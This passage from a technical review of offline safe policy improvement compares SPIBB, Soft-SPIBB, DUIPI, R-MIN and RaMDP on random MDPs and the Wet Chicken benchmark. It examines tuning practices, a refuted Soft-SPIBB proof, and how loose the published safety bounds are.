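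Safety depended more strongly on the amount of data. On very small datasets, SPIBB with the estimated baseline had a 1%-quantile close to that of the estimated baseline, because few state-action pairs reach the threshold and the algorithm mostly copies the estimate, including its errors. By around 100 trajectories, its 1%-quantile was close to that of SPIBB with the true baseline. Soft-SPIBB followed the same pattern. Estimating the baseline therefore reduces performance almost only in the worst runs with small datasets, which SPI methods are designed to prevent.

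Basic RL and RaMDP do not need the baseline, so they are the fair alternatives when it is unknown. Their means were fairly high, but their 1%-quantiles were often far below that of the estimated baseline itself. If safety matters, someone who has a few hundred trajectories but does not know the baseline policy would therefore still do better to estimate it and run SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB.

### The price of estimation in the guarantee

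Simão and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with an SPI guarantee keeps one when it uses the estimated baseline, with a larger allowed loss:

ζ_estimated = ζ + [2R_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of trajectories and R_max is the largest possible reward. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The extra term doesn't depend on the threshold or on ε, so greater caution can't reduce it. This is unavoidable, because otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guaranteed improvement.

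The term counts trajectories, not moves. A single trajectory can contain thousands of moves and still be misleading, because each state depends on the states before it.

For the random MDPs, with γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, the extra term is about 220 at 10 trajectories and 16 at 2,000. No policy can lose more than 1 in these MDPs, so the theorem gives no protection at any of the tested dataset sizes. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories, but in the experiment the difference in the worst runs had mostly disappeared by 100.

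### Weak baselines and larger problems

The formula is the same for weak and strong baselines, but estimating the baseline should hurt performance more when the baseline is strong. In a state without visits, the estimated baseline picks actions at random. This hardly matters at η = 0.1, where the true baseline is little better than random, but at η = 0.9 it replaces a good policy with a random one. Simão and colleagues say only that their results at η = 0.1 are similar and omit the curves, so the published evidence doesn't show whether the loss is smaller there, or by how much.

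The same paper does give exact figures for the helicopter task. Its states are continuous, so visits to each one can't be counted, and Simão and colleagues estimated the baseline in two other ways. One counts visits to nearby states as partial visits, and the other trains a neural network to predict the recorded actions. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs in which the learned policy scored above the baseline's average.

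| Method | Baseline | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Neural estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB | Count-based estimate | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural estimate | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Count-based estimate | 78.5% | 98.0% |
| RaMDP | Not needed | 0.6% | 87.6% |

Evaluation is noisy on this task, and the baseline beats its own average in only 49.9% of runs, so some of the apparent failures are measurement error. But the drop at 3,000 transitions is far too large for noise alone to explain. When the baseline was unknown, the share of runs at or below its average rose from 1% to more than 20% for Soft-SPIBB, and from 7% to more than 40% for SPIBB.

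Soft-SPIBB depended less than SPIBB on the quality of the baseline estimate. With 10,000 transitions, the count-based estimate scored only 1.26 when used as a policy, compared with 2.27 for the true baseline. Replacing the true baseline with this estimate lowered Soft-SPIBB's average from 3.54 to 3.45 and SPIBB's from 3.34 to 2.75. SPIBB has to reproduce the estimate's mistakes wherever data are scarce, while Soft-SPIBB can use its budget to correct some of them.

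## Nine algorithms on random MDPs and the Wet Chicken river

Laroche and Tachet des Combes took part in all the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB experiments from 2018 to 2020 described above. A different group ran a large comparison, which Scholl began in a master's thesis of April 2021 and published with colleagues in 2022. They ran nine algorithms 10,000 times each on two benchmarks, the random MDPs with a second goal and the Wet Chicken river.

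Five of the nine algorithms have already appeared: Basic RL, RaMDP, Π_b-SPIBB, Π_≤b-SPIBB and Approx-Soft-SPIBB. The other four are DUIPI, R-MIN, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, a version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB with an extra constraint that makes a safety proof possible. Scholl and colleagues left out HCPI and Robust MDP because they performed poorly in 2019. They also left out Exact-Soft-SPIBB, which had numerical errors with every solver Scholl tried and took about ten times as long as the other methods.

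### DUIPI

RaMDP's penalty depends only on how often the data contain an action. DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration), which Schneegass, Hans and Udluft introduced in 2010, estimates how uncertain the action's value is and subtracts a multiple of that:

Q_u(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ξ × √Var(Q(s, a))

The user chooses ξ, the number of standard deviations to subtract. To find the variance, DUIPI starts from the uncertainty in the transition probabilities and follows it through the equation for Q. If a quantity f depends on several uncertain inputs X₁, X₂, …, then approximately

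Var(f) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂Xᵢ)² × Var(Xᵢ)

For Q(s, a), with known rewards, this gives

Var(Q(s, a)) = Σₛ′ [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]² Var(P̂(s′ | s, a)) + Σₛ′ [γP̂(s′ | s, a)]² Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′)² Var(Q(s′, a′))

The first sum is the uncertainty about where the action leads. The second is the uncertainty passed back from the next states, so a well-sampled action still gets a penalty if it leads to poorly sampled states. DUIPI updates the variances and the values together in each iteration. The papers print this formula with some squares missing or misplaced, probably by mistake, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the released code.

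The rule for Var(f) ignores correlations between the inputs, hence the "diagonal approximation" in the name. Schneegass and colleagues found that ignoring them mattered on a problem with 6 states and 2 actions but not on one with 18 states and 4 actions, so Scholl considered the approximation safe for the larger benchmarks.

DUIPI estimates the transition probabilities as if every action had led to every state 0.1 times. With 50 states, that adds five imaginary observations to each action. DUIPI therefore treats an action that never occurs in the data as equally likely to lead to any state, including the goal. The standard deviation of that action's estimated value is about 40% of the average state's value. With ξ = 0.1 the penalty is only 4%, so the untried action can easily look better than the known ones.

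Scholl saw DUIPI choose such actions and added a fix that gives an action zero probability if the data contain no example of it, unless the data contain no example of any action in that state. This improved performance so much that all the published comparisons use the fixed version. On the random MDPs, the best ξ fell from 0.5 to 0.1, presumably because the penalty no longer had to keep the policy away from untried actions. The fix also makes DUIPI a hybrid of the two families, since it restricts the policy as well as lowering value estimates.

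DUIPI does not protect against a short lucky streak. In the left-or-right example, with 0.1 imaginary observations of each outcome, going right has an estimated value of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.116, and going left has an estimated value of 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.111. The standard deviations are similar, even though there are nine times as many tries to the left, because both tries to the right had the same outcome and DUIPI estimates that this outcome is nearly certain. As a result, it goes right for any ξ below about 67.

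### R-MIN and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB

R-MIN inverts R-MAX, an exploration method by Brafman and Tennenholtz that gives rarely tried state-action pairs the highest possible value so that the agent will try them. R-MIN instead gives every pair with a count of N∧ or less the lowest possible value, R_min / (1 − γ), where R_min is the smallest reward. This value is 0 on both benchmarks. Because R-MIN assigns this value in every round of evaluation, actions that lead to poorly sampled pairs lose value too.

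In the left-or-right example with N∧ = 3, R-MIN assigns a value of 0 to going right and always goes left, which is optimal. Its weakness is that when every action in a state has a value of 0, it has no basis for choosing between them, whereas SPIBB would copy the baseline. On a random MDP, ten trajectories from a strong baseline contain fewer moves than there are state-action pairs, so most pairs stay below the threshold.

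Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB applies the idea behind Π_≤b-SPIBB to Soft-SPIBB's error budget. It charges only for increases in an action's probability:

Σₐ e(s, a) × max{0, π_new(a | s) − π_baseline(a | s)} ≤ ε

Dropping a rarely tried action therefore carries no penalty except the one for giving its probability to another action. The table shows the method applied to the earlier four-action example, where actions 1 and 4 have an error of 2 and the others have an error of 0.5.

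| Action | Baseline | Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε = 1 | Lower-Approx, ε = 0.5 | Lower-Approx, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Average estimated value | 2.6 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.58 |

At the same ε, the new method is much riskier on action 4. Scholl and colleagues ended up giving it exactly half of Approx-Soft-SPIBB's budget on both benchmarks. With that budget, its first move in a state can shift as much probability to a rare action as Approx-Soft-SPIBB's can, and it can shift more from a rare action to a common one. The larger shift helps when the actions the baseline rarely takes are poor ones. Like Π_≤b-SPIBB, the method has no safety proof.

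### The river

In Wet Chicken, which Scholl and colleagues took from a 2009 paper by Hans and Udluft, a person in a small boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The river is a five-by-five grid, where x runs from 0 to 4 toward the waterfall and y runs from 0 to 4 across the river. The reward at each step depends on the boat's position, rising from 0 at the end farthest from the waterfall to 4 at the edge. A boat that goes over starts again at (0, 0), and the task never ends.

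There are five actions. The person can drift, hold (one cell back), paddle back (two cells back), or move one cell left or right across the river. The current and the turbulence then also move the boat:

new x = x + effect of the action + v + τb, rounded to the nearest cell

Here v = 0.6y is the speed of the stream, b = 3.5 − v is the strength of the turbulence, and τ is a random number between −1 and 1. The table shows how far a drifting boat can move in one step, before rounding.

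| y | Stream | Turbulence | Movement along the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | −2.3 to 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −1.1 to 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 to 3.5 |

Scholl designed the baseline by hand. It steers for the middle of the river, (2, 2), and paddles back once there. In 10% of steps it picks one of the five actions at random, because otherwise the data would contain only one action per cell. The optimal policy is similar but steers for (3, 3) instead. Paddling back cannot take the boat over the waterfall from either cell, but the next position averages about 2.8 when the boat starts from (3, 3) and only 1.3 when it starts from (2, 2). The baseline's performance of 29.8 corresponds to a reward of about 1.5 per step, compared with 2.2 for the optimal policy (43.1) and 1.0 for the uniform one (20.7).

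Unlike the baselines in the random MDPs, which start from the optimal policy and therefore tend to favour good actions, this one repeats a plausible design mistake at every opportunity. Its quality η is about 0.41, which leaves much more room for improvement than η = 0.9. In each cell, the baseline chooses each action other than its preferred one only 2% of the time, so with a threshold of 7, SPIBB needs about 400 visits to a cell before it can switch to such an action.

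Some observations are also more informative than others. In the random MDPs, every action has four possible next states. On the river, drifting at y = 4 has only about three possible outcomes, while drifting at y = 0 can carry the boat almost anywhere along its lane. Ten observations of each are not equally reliable, but SPIBB, R-MIN and RaMDP treat them the same.

Wet Chicken also gives a reward at every step, which makes some lucky observations far more damaging. A boat that drifts at (4, 1) goes over the waterfall 52% of the time and stays in place 17% of the time. If the dataset contains only one such attempt, and the boat stayed in place, then in the estimated model the boat can stay at the edge forever, for a return of 4 / (1 − 0.95) = 80, nearly twice the optimal performance.

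To see how common good policies are, Scholl sampled a million deterministic policies on each benchmark. On a random MDP, the policies' performance followed a symmetric bell curve. On the river, most policies performed poorly, with the lowest performance at around 3, and the rule behind the baseline did better than a large majority of them.

### Results on the random MDPs

The results from 2021 and 2022 are again shown as curves, without a table of scores. The baseline quality on the random MDPs was 0.9, measured before the second goal was added.

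| Method | Mean performance | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | Among the best two from 20 trajectories | Very poor on small datasets |
| DUIPI | Among the best two from 20 trajectories | Very poor below 100 trajectories, the best above that |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Just behind the best two | Best in the SPIBB family |
| Basic RL | Just behind the best two | Worst overall |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Slightly lower, with the Adv version last of the two | Close behind Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB |
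| R-MIN | Poor on small datasets, then catches up | Very poor, especially on small datasets |
| Π_≤b-SPIBB and Π_b-SPIBB | Lowest | Behind the Soft methods, with Π_b-SPIBB last |

The figure of 20 trajectories is from *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*; the thesis puts it at 50.

With fewer than 100 trajectories, all the SPIBB methods did extremely well in the worst 1% of runs because they fall back on the baseline, while the other algorithms have to relearn what the baseline already does well.

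On the random MDPs, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the safest method only up to about 100 trajectories. Beyond that, DUIPI was better both on average and in its worst runs. This contradicts Scholl and colleagues' conclusion that Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is the safest method in both families.

The differences are too large to be noise. Scholl gives a standard error below 0.001 for every mean and between 0.003 and 0.006 for the 1%-CVaR. With 10,000 runs, a standard error below 0.001 implies that individual scores have a standard deviation below 0.1, so the worst 1% of runs can average at most about 1.0 below the method's mean. If Scholl computed the errors on the normalised scale of the charts, this limit applies even to Basic RL.

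Scholl also tried replacing the second goal with a trap, a state that ends the trajectory with a reward of −1. The results were so similar that he left them out.

### Results on the river

RaMDP had the best mean performance on Wet Chicken too. The SPIBB family was close behind, led by Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. R-MIN performed extremely poorly on small datasets but improved strongly with more data. Basic RL and DUIPI had the worst mean performance.

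In the worst 1% of runs, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best, followed by the other two Soft methods. RaMDP and R-MIN were clearly worse than the SPIBB family, and Basic RL scored too low to appear on the chart. Standard errors are larger here than on the random MDPs, so small gaps within the SPIBB family are less certain. They are mostly below 0.2 for that family and up to 0.7 for Basic RL, RaMDP and R-MIN.

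The lucky drift at (4, 1) may explain why RaMDP can have the best mean and still produce bad runs. With the chosen κ of 2, RaMDP subtracts 2 per step from the reward of an action observed once, so the apparent value of staying at the edge falls from 80 to 40, about what a good policy earns. But if the data contain two such attempts and both were lucky, which happens 3% of the time, the penalty is only 1.41 and the apparent value is still 52.

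DUIPI's poor mean is more surprising, since only DUIPI was designed to measure differences in noise. Scholl and colleagues think it struggled to estimate the variance in such a complex environment. This is likely because DUIPI ignores correlations. The probabilities of an action's outcomes must add up to 1, so if one estimate is too high, the others are too low in total. When all the outcomes have similar values, these errors nearly cancel out, but DUIPI adds them up as if they were independent.

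Suppose ten tries of an action led equally often to two cells worth 30 and 32. Without the imaginary observations, the standard deviation of the action's value is about 0.3, but DUIPI's formula gives about 6.6. At ξ = 0.5 the penalty is 3.3, which is more than the difference between the two cells' values. Values in the random MDPs lie between 0 and 1 and differ more relative to their size, so the problem should be smaller there.

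Such an exaggerated penalty favours the actions with the most data, which are the ones the baseline usually takes. The resulting policy would rarely be much better or much worse than the baseline. The thesis supports this reading, since it ranks DUIPI with the SPIBB family, ahead of RaMDP and R-MIN, on performance in the worst 1% of runs.

Scholl and colleagues conclude that methods that lower value estimates perform better on average, while methods that restrict the policy are safer, especially when data are scarce. Both benchmarks support the claim about safety, but the claim about average performance rests mainly on RaMDP's results, because DUIPI led on only one benchmark and R-MIN on neither.

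### Why the original SPIBB methods rank lower than in 2019

In the first random MDP experiments of 2019, Π_≤b-SPIBB had the best mean at η = 0.9, but in the 2022 comparison both SPIBB variants had the lowest means. Most of this change comes from the second goal, which had already put SPIBB behind Basic RL, RaMDP and Soft-SPIBB in July 2019.

Scholl searched for the threshold again with the second goal in place and also settled on N∧ = 10, which makes a badly chosen threshold less likely as another reason. However, he gave priority to runs that did not fall below the baseline, and a lower threshold might have given a better mean.

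In 2019, RaMDP's policies stopped heading for the goal once κ reached 0.0035. Scholl set κ to 0.05, about 14 times as high, and RaMDP still had one of the two best means. He writes that his version adjusts the rewards exactly as the earlier code did, so the two programs must differ somewhere else, perhaps in how they treat the goal state. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that the narrow range of κ in 2019 was a side effect of the code.

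On the river, SPIBB ranks below the Soft methods, but both its variants beat Basic RL and DUIPI on average. The thesis also tests a version of the river with continuous positions, using neural networks instead of tables of values, and SPIBB came first in that small experiment.

| Method | Mean after 3,000 steps of data | Mean after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.411 | 2.411 |
| SPIBB | 2.474 | 2.483 |
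| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 2.450 | 2.473 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB | 2.450 | 2.464 |
| RaMDP | 1.903 | 1.767 |
| Basic RL with a neural network | 1.068 | 1.119 |

These are averages over 100 runs, with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.005 for the SPIBB family. Scholl could try only a few settings and warns against reading the table as a ranking. Still, it shows that the order within the SPIBB family can change, and that RaMDP does not achieve a high mean on every version of the problem.

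The team that ran the 2022 comparison developed one of its most successful methods, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, and one team member, Udluft, co-developed another, DUIPI. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt the results. Wienhöft and colleagues in 2023 and Engelen and colleagues in 2025 instead studied how much tighter bounds and known structure can help SPIBB.

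### Settings chosen on the true model

Scholl and colleagues searched for each method's best setting on each benchmark separately.

| Method | Setting | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | κ | 0.05 | 2 |
| DUIPI | ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R-MIN | N∧ | 3 | 3 |
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB | N∧ | 10 | 7 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 2 | 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε | 1 | 0.5 |

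The Soft methods also have a failure probability δ, which Scholl and colleagues set to 1. Taken literally, this means there is no guarantee, but δ has little influence on the policy. On the random MDPs, δ = 1 with ε = 2 gives the same policies as δ = 0.05 with ε = 2.45, so fixing δ avoids a separate search over its values.

Scholl chose the settings by eye. For each one, he plotted the distribution of true performance over more than 10,000 runs and looked at the share of runs below the baseline. He then picked a setting that was safe and still improved a lot. The plots show directly how often a method fails, but the thesis doesn't list the percentages.

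The procedure left room for judgement. In the text, Scholl chooses ε = 1 for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on the random MDPs, rejecting ε = 2 because of its results with 10 and 20 trajectories. However, the appendix and both papers list ε = 2.

A real user could not draw such plots, just as they could not run the 2019 searches. Scholl defends the approach by arguing that it keeps the results comparable with the 2019 experiments, that many of the methods have no theory from which to derive a setting, and that the best value depends less on the experimenter's opinion than a guess would. All the methods also received the same treatment.

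Equal treatment makes the comparison a fair measure of what each method can achieve, but it favours methods that need precise tuning. If a user carried RaMDP's κ of 0.05 over from the random MDPs to the river, the lucky drift at (4, 1) would still seem worth 79, and RaMDP would behave much like Basic RL, one of the worst methods there. Carrying over SPIBB's threshold of 10 would mean that an action the baseline takes 2% of the time needs about 550 visits to its cell instead of 400, so SPIBB would improve more slowly but remain cautious.

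RaMDP's problem is partly the unit in which κ is measured. A κ of 0.05 on the random MDPs is 5% of the largest possible return, and a κ of 2 on the river is 2.5%, so the two settings are closer than they look. A user who scaled κ by the largest possible return would get much closer to the right value. Publishing each method's results on one benchmark with the settings from the other would show how much of the ranking depends on tuning.

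### Choosing a policy from the data alone

A realistic alternative is to train policies with several methods and settings, then use the dataset to choose among them. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) calls this offline policy selection and describes the straightforward approach of estimating each policy's performance from the data and choosing the policy with the highest estimate. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) treats choosing settings as the same problem and estimates a probability distribution over each policy's performance instead of a single value.

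Choosing the policy with the highest estimated performance can undo the safety mechanism of SPI. If the estimates come from the model the algorithms trained on, which is itself estimated, Basic RL is always selected, because its policy is by definition the best in that model. In that case, the selection has to account for uncertainty.

Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *An Offline Risk-aware Policy Selection Method for Bayesian Markov Decision Processes*, propose Exploitation vs Caution (EvC). EvC starts with a fixed set of candidate policies, for example from existing algorithms, and computes a Bayesian posterior over the possible MDPs given the data. It evaluates each candidate across that posterior and picks the one with the best risk-aware score, such as a low quantile or the CVaR.

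In the left-or-right example, suppose that every success rate is equally likely before any data are collected, and that the candidates are the baseline, a policy that always goes left, and a policy that always goes right.

| Candidate | Average over the posterior | 5% quantile | 25% quantile | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Baseline | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
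| Always left | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The worst policy scores highest on average, the baseline scores highest at the 5% quantile, and going right again scores highest at the 25% quantile. EvC therefore still has a setting, but it represents how much risk the user accepts, and the user can choose it without knowing the true model.

Angelotti and colleagues report that EvC selected robust policies on several small discrete problems. Angelotti released the code in *Exploitation vs Caution*, under the account giorgioangel. The code covers a ring, a chain and a frozen lake, and compares methods including SPIBB but none of the four new ones from 2022. The work appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, according to *Selecting the best RL result from offline RL*.

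EvC can only be as good as its candidate policies. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that EvC evaluates the risk of existing policies but does not produce risk-sensitive ones. EvC also needs a lot of computation, and Angelotti and colleagues recommend it when computing time is not a concern.

Tuning on information a user would not have is a problem throughout offline reinforcement learning. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) write in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods rely on undocumented trials in the real environment to choose their settings. Their method, SOReL, learns a posterior over the environment's dynamics and uses it to estimate performance and choose settings from the data alone. A companion method, TOReL, does the same tuning for other algorithms.

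## Whether the guarantees hold and whether they say anything

The comparisons so far ranked methods by their results, using settings that experimenters had tuned on the true model. These rankings don't establish whether a method's guarantee is valid or informative. The proof can be wrong, as it was for Soft-SPIBB, or the allowed loss ζ can be so large that no policy could exceed it, as with Π_b-SPIBB at the thresholds people use.

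### The failed proof for Soft-SPIBB

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe in 2019. Their theorem for the full algorithm assumes that there is a constant κ below 1/γ such that, for every state-action pair,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) π_baseline(a′ | s′) e(s′, a′) ≤ κ e(s, a)

The sum runs over all next states s′ and next actions a′, and e is the estimation error, which shrinks with the square root of the count. The left side is the expected error at the next step if the baseline chooses the next action. Under the assumption, with γ = 0.95, this expected error is at most about 5% larger than the error at the current step.

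The proof needs this limit because an action's estimated value includes errors from later steps. If the expected error grows by a factor of κ per step and discounting multiplies it by γ, the errors add up to e(s, a) × (1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …). That sum is finite only if κγ is below 1.

Scholl and colleagues proved in 2022 that the assumption is false in general. Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n = 2 and the dataset contains 100 passes, 50 to each end state. The error at the end states is then √2, or 1.41, times the error at the start, while the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. More data doesn't help, because the visits to the start are always split among the end states. With 90 passes to one end state and 10 to the other, the factor rises to 2.1.

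With n end states, the factor is at least √n. Two end states therefore break the assumption whenever γ is above 1/√2 (about 0.707), and adding more breaks it for smaller γ. The example also works if the task never ends, since the end states could lead back to the start.

A pair with no data also breaks the assumption, because its error is infinite. Scholl points out in his thesis that this happens in almost every dataset that leaves some pairs unvisited. Capping the error at 2, its largest possible value, avoids this problem, but the counterexample with the end states still holds.

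Ordinary problems are unlikely to satisfy the assumption. The state-action pair with the highest count has the smallest error in the dataset, so the pairs that follow it need errors almost as small. At γ = 0.95, they need roughly 90% as many observations as that pair. The data will rarely be spread that evenly, because a strong baseline takes a few actions most of the time and each leads to several different states.

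Scholl and colleagues tested this assumption on the random MDPs from the Soft-SPIBB experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied it for every pair. The thesis reports that even with capped errors and 10,000 trajectories (five times the largest dataset in the 2019 comparison), at least 30 of the roughly 200 pairs broke the assumption at γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, and at least 10 did at γ = 0.7.

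The counterexample refutes the proof but doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. In an MDP with a single action, every policy is the same, so the algorithm can't do harm. Its good experimental results also stand, but no theorem now supports extending them to untested problems. Simão and colleagues had repeated the safety claim. Their result for estimated baselines only extends a guarantee that an algorithm already has, so it still applies to Π_b-SPIBB but not to Soft-SPIBB.

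A valid proof would have added little in practice. One term of the theorem's allowed loss is

εV_max × (1 + γ) / [(1 − γ)² (1 − κγ)]

With the 2019 settings of ε = 2 and γ = 0.95, and with V_max = 1 and κ = 1, this term is 31,200, although no policy can lose more than 1 on those problems.

### The repaired algorithm

The other theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues, for policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every state, does not need the assumption about errors, but it also needed a correction. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a value computed from the estimated model. The inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, and the computed value is not such an average. Scholl and colleagues replaced that value with Q̂_D(s, a), the plain average of the returns observed after taking action a in state s.

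The average observed return and the estimated model's value can differ considerably. Suppose an action occurs twice in the data, and both times it leads to the same next state and then to the goal. The dataset also contains 18 other visits to that next state, 10 of which reached the goal. Ignoring discounting, the average observed return is 1.0, while the estimated model gives 0.6 because it pools all 20 visits. The estimated model makes better use of the data, but only the average return has the property that the proof requires.

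Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB ("Adv" is short for "advantageous") keeps the error budget of Approx-Soft-SPIBB and adds a second condition in every state:

Σₐ Q̂_D(s, a) π_new(a | s) ≥ Σₐ Q̂_D(s, a) π_baseline(a | s)

The algorithm still chooses its changes by their value in the estimated model, but it also keeps a running balance based on the observed returns. The balance starts at zero. Moving 0.1 of probability to an action whose average return is 1 higher adds 0.1 to the balance. The estimated model may then favour an action whose average return is 0.5 lower, and with that balance the algorithm can move at most 0.2 of probability to it.

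The new policy then meets the SPI criterion, with failure probability δ, for an allowed loss of

ζ = εG_max / (1 − γ)

where G_max is an upper limit on the absolute value of any single return. This replaces V_max because a single return can lie further from zero than any expected return.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference in performance. Each visit that the new policy makes to a state contributes

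Σₐ Q(s, a) [π_new(a | s) − π_baseline(a | s)]

where Q is the baseline's true action value. If one substitutes the observed averages for Q, the second condition ensures that no contribution is negative. The substitution introduces an error of at most εG_max per visit, because of the error budget. The discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset. More data shrinks the errors e(s, a), so the policy can change more within the same ε, but the guaranteed minimum doesn't change.

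The guarantee is empty at the settings used in the ranking experiments because the allowed loss exceeds the range of returns. On the random MDPs, ε = 2 allows a loss of 40, or 20 after shifting the rewards so that returns lie between −0.5 and 0.5. On Wet Chicken, where returns lie between 0 and 80, ε = 1 allows a loss of 800.

### What Π_b-SPIBB's guarantee allowed in the benchmarks

For Π_b-SPIBB, the doubt concerns the size of the allowed loss. The random MDPs have 50 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and a threshold of 10. At δ = 0.05, the bound without its last bracket is

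ζ = (4 / 0.05) × √( (2/10) × log( 2 × 50 × 4 × 2⁵⁰ / 0.05 ) ) = 80 × 2.95 ≈ 236

The last bracket subtracts the estimated model's predicted improvement, which is at most 1. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, no run could have violated this guarantee. The same calculation gives similar results for the other benchmarks. For Wet Chicken, it uses a V_max of about 20, the value Scholl and colleagues give after centring the performances around zero.

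| Benchmark | Threshold N∧ | Error limit (the square root) | Allowed loss ζ | Largest loss possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 10 | 2.95 | 236 | Below 1 |
| Gridworld | 5 | 3.20 | 256 | 0.4 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 0.72 | 57 | 0.4 |
| Wet Chicken | 7 | 2.72 | 4,350 | Below 30 |

Laroche and colleagues dismissed the older bound from Petrik and colleagues as trivial because its error limit of 2 carries no information. By that standard, their own bound was also trivial on the random MDPs. The error limit falls below 2 only when the threshold reaches 22, and ζ falls to 1 only when the threshold reaches about 559,000.

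Laroche and colleagues also wrote that the theory predicts a normalised performance of −0.5 against a strong baseline. With the figures assumed earlier for those MDPs (0.56 for the baseline and 0.60 for the optimal policy), a ζ of 236 corresponds to a normalised score of about −5,900. The worst possible policy, which never reaches the goal, scores −14. The theorem is therefore compatible with any result, including all of Basic RL's, so the observed losses are not evidence for it. The threshold would have to be about 1.4 billion for the bound to rule out scores below −0.5.

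The safety of Π_b-SPIBB in those experiments is real, but it is an empirical finding about a cautious algorithm.

### A threshold of two million

For Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues started from the allowed loss instead. They wanted ζ to be at most 8, with δ = 0.05. Solving the bound for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32 V_max² log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) / [ ζ² (1 − γ)² ]

With 25 states, five actions, γ = 0.95 and V_max = 20, this comes to about 2.07 million. The paper and Scholl's thesis both give 1,832,114. Their printed formula has V_max instead of V_max², which would give only about 103,000, so the missing square is a misprint that didn't affect the calculation. The printed figure matches δ = 0.95 exactly, so the calculation probably used the confidence level instead of the failure probability. The corrected threshold is 13% higher, which strengthens their conclusion.

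They concluded that the guarantee is useless on this problem. The baseline in their test takes each non-preferred action 4% of the time, so a cell needs about 52 million visits before such an action passes the threshold there. If the boat spent equal time in all 25 cells, that would take 1.3 billion steps. With much less data, Π_b-SPIBB just returns the baseline, so they left it out of the test. Bounds published since 2023 require fewer observations, and Engelen and colleagues describe how to find the threshold for a given ζ and δ by binary search.

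### The direct test of 2022

That left two algorithms, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB and DUIPI. Scholl and colleagues ran both on Wet Chicken at settings chosen to make the guarantees meaningful, with 10,000 runs and datasets of 5,000 to 1,000,000 steps. The baseline still steers for the middle of the river but picks a random action in 20% of steps instead of 10%, which lowers its performance from 29.8 to 29.5.

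Every setting in the experiments was chosen so that the guarantee should hold in at least 99% of runs. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε is 0.01. Returns lie between 0 and 80, so G_max is 40 after centring, and the allowed loss is 0.01 × 40 / 0.05 = 8. The guaranteed minimum is therefore 29.5 − 8 = 21.5 at every dataset size. The experiments include two versions of the error function, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one on an inequality by Maurer and Pontil.

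| Steps of data | Adv, Hoeffding: 1%-CVaR | Adv, Maurer–Pontil: 1%-CVaR | Adv, both versions: guaranteed minimum | DUIPI: 1%-CVaR | DUIPI: guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
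| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

No run violated its guarantee. Every 1%-CVaR in the table is above 29.5, so at every dataset size, fewer than 1% of runs fell even slightly below the baseline.

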